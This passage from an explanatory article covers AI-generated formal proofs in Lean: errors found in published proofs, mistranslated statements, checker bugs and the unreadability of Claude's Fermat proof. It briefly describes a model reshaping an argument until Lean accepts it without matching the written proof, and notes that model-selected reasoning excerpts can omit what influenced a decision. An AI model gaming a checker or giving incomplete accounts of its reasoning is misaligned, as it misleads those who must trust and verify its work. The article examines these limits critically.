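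The work exposed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that it had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they proved it by a different route.

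Experts had relied on these arguments for decades, so the errors are good evidence that a formal checker catches mistakes that careful readers miss. Formalization projects of this size are becoming routine. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, released in November, covers an algebraic geometry reference work of about 7,500 pages.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A checker can confirm that a formal statement follows from formal premises, but not that either means what the original text meant. Suppose a system receives two sentences, "Anne is kind" and "Only kind people are nice", and has to decide whether Anne is nice. A model might translate the second sentence as

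∀x (Kind(x) → Nice(x)),

which means that all kind people are nice. The solver then proves that Anne is nice, and every step is valid. But the correct translation is

∀x (Nice(x) → Kind(x)),

from which nothing follows about whether Anne is nice. The answer should have been "Unknown". In the earlier pipelines, a reader could compare each conclusion with the original English sentences. Here, someone has to read the formulas to find the mistake.

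Experts make such errors too. *ReForm*, a 2025 paper on translating mathematics into Lean, introduced a set of 859 translations that experts had checked for changes in meaning. It reports that human experts had got the meaning wrong in 38.5% of cases in the harder of two collections of problems. A translation can therefore look right to a specialist and pass Lean's checks without matching the original. The figure doesn't measure how often the leading models of late 2026 make such errors.

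For a single famous theorem, the risk is easy to control because people only have to check the final statement. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a few lines of Lean, and a person wrote it before the agents began. A separate program then confirmed that the agents had proved exactly that statement. The 29,500 intermediate theorems don't need the same scrutiny, since an odd definition in one of them can't weaken a conclusion that is correctly stated and fully proved.

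In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's proof with the papers behind it. The final statement was right, but some intermediate results covered only special cases or used different definitions. These differences matter if someone wants to know whether the original proof was right.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) makes the same distinction more forcefully. A model that has to satisfy Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it, so its success doesn't show that the written argument was correct. One of the paper's examples is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. The paper shows that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the written proof.

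They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, a standard example of a problem no program can solve. This rules out a translator that is always right, but it doesn't show how often a good translator will fail on ordinary texts, which is what most users need to know.

The checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made Lean appear to accept a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem. The bug was outside the kernel, and the false proof was detectable because it depended on an extra axiom, or basic assumption. Anthropic's final check would have rejected it, because that check allows only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic also ran its proof through a second, independently written kernel.

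In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains that AI-written code needs certain tests before "checked in Lean" means much. It adds that nobody had yet run these tests systematically on OpenAI's papers. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of them had been formalized.

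Formal checking is harder outside mathematics. The four premises about the bridge imply both that it is safe to open and that it isn't. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a solver could use these premises to prove any claim. A careful system would test the premises for consistency first. But no solver can determine whether "safe" means the same thing in an engineer's report as in the rule, which the official who opens the bridge needs to know.

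### Every step is open, but who can follow it?

Every step of a formal proof is open to inspection, so in one sense it fully answers the transparency complaint. But hardly anyone could read the 13 million lines of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof, Claude listed "Not readable as mathematics" among its faults. Anthropic removed the agents' comments before publication because they mixed mathematics with project notes. About two in five of the theorem statements within the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word.

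Anthropic published a written walk-through alongside the code, and doesn't think formal proofs should replace explanations that people can understand. But Lean doesn't check the walk-through, so a reader who relies on it still has to trust a plausible account of the proof, although the theorem is true even if that account is wrong.

A formal proof also doesn't record why the model took a particular route. On the ninth day, an agent was working on a lemma about a group acting on a ring-shaped region. It found what it called "a beautiful route" that involved counting the points where a function equals zero, but returned to its earlier plan because the new route needed a theorem the project didn't yet have. A reader of the Lean code would see only the steps that the agents finally submitted.

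This episode is public because Anthropic released excerpts from Claude's reasoning. Claude chose most of them itself, and such reasoning can leave out what influenced a decision, as the experiments with hints showed. SCOPE's records are more systematic because they include the probability of every operation the model considered. But a probability doesn't explain why the model preferred an operation, and it can be a poor guide to correctness. In the version that solved 117 problems, the model gave 55 of its 101 wrong choices a probability of at least 90%.
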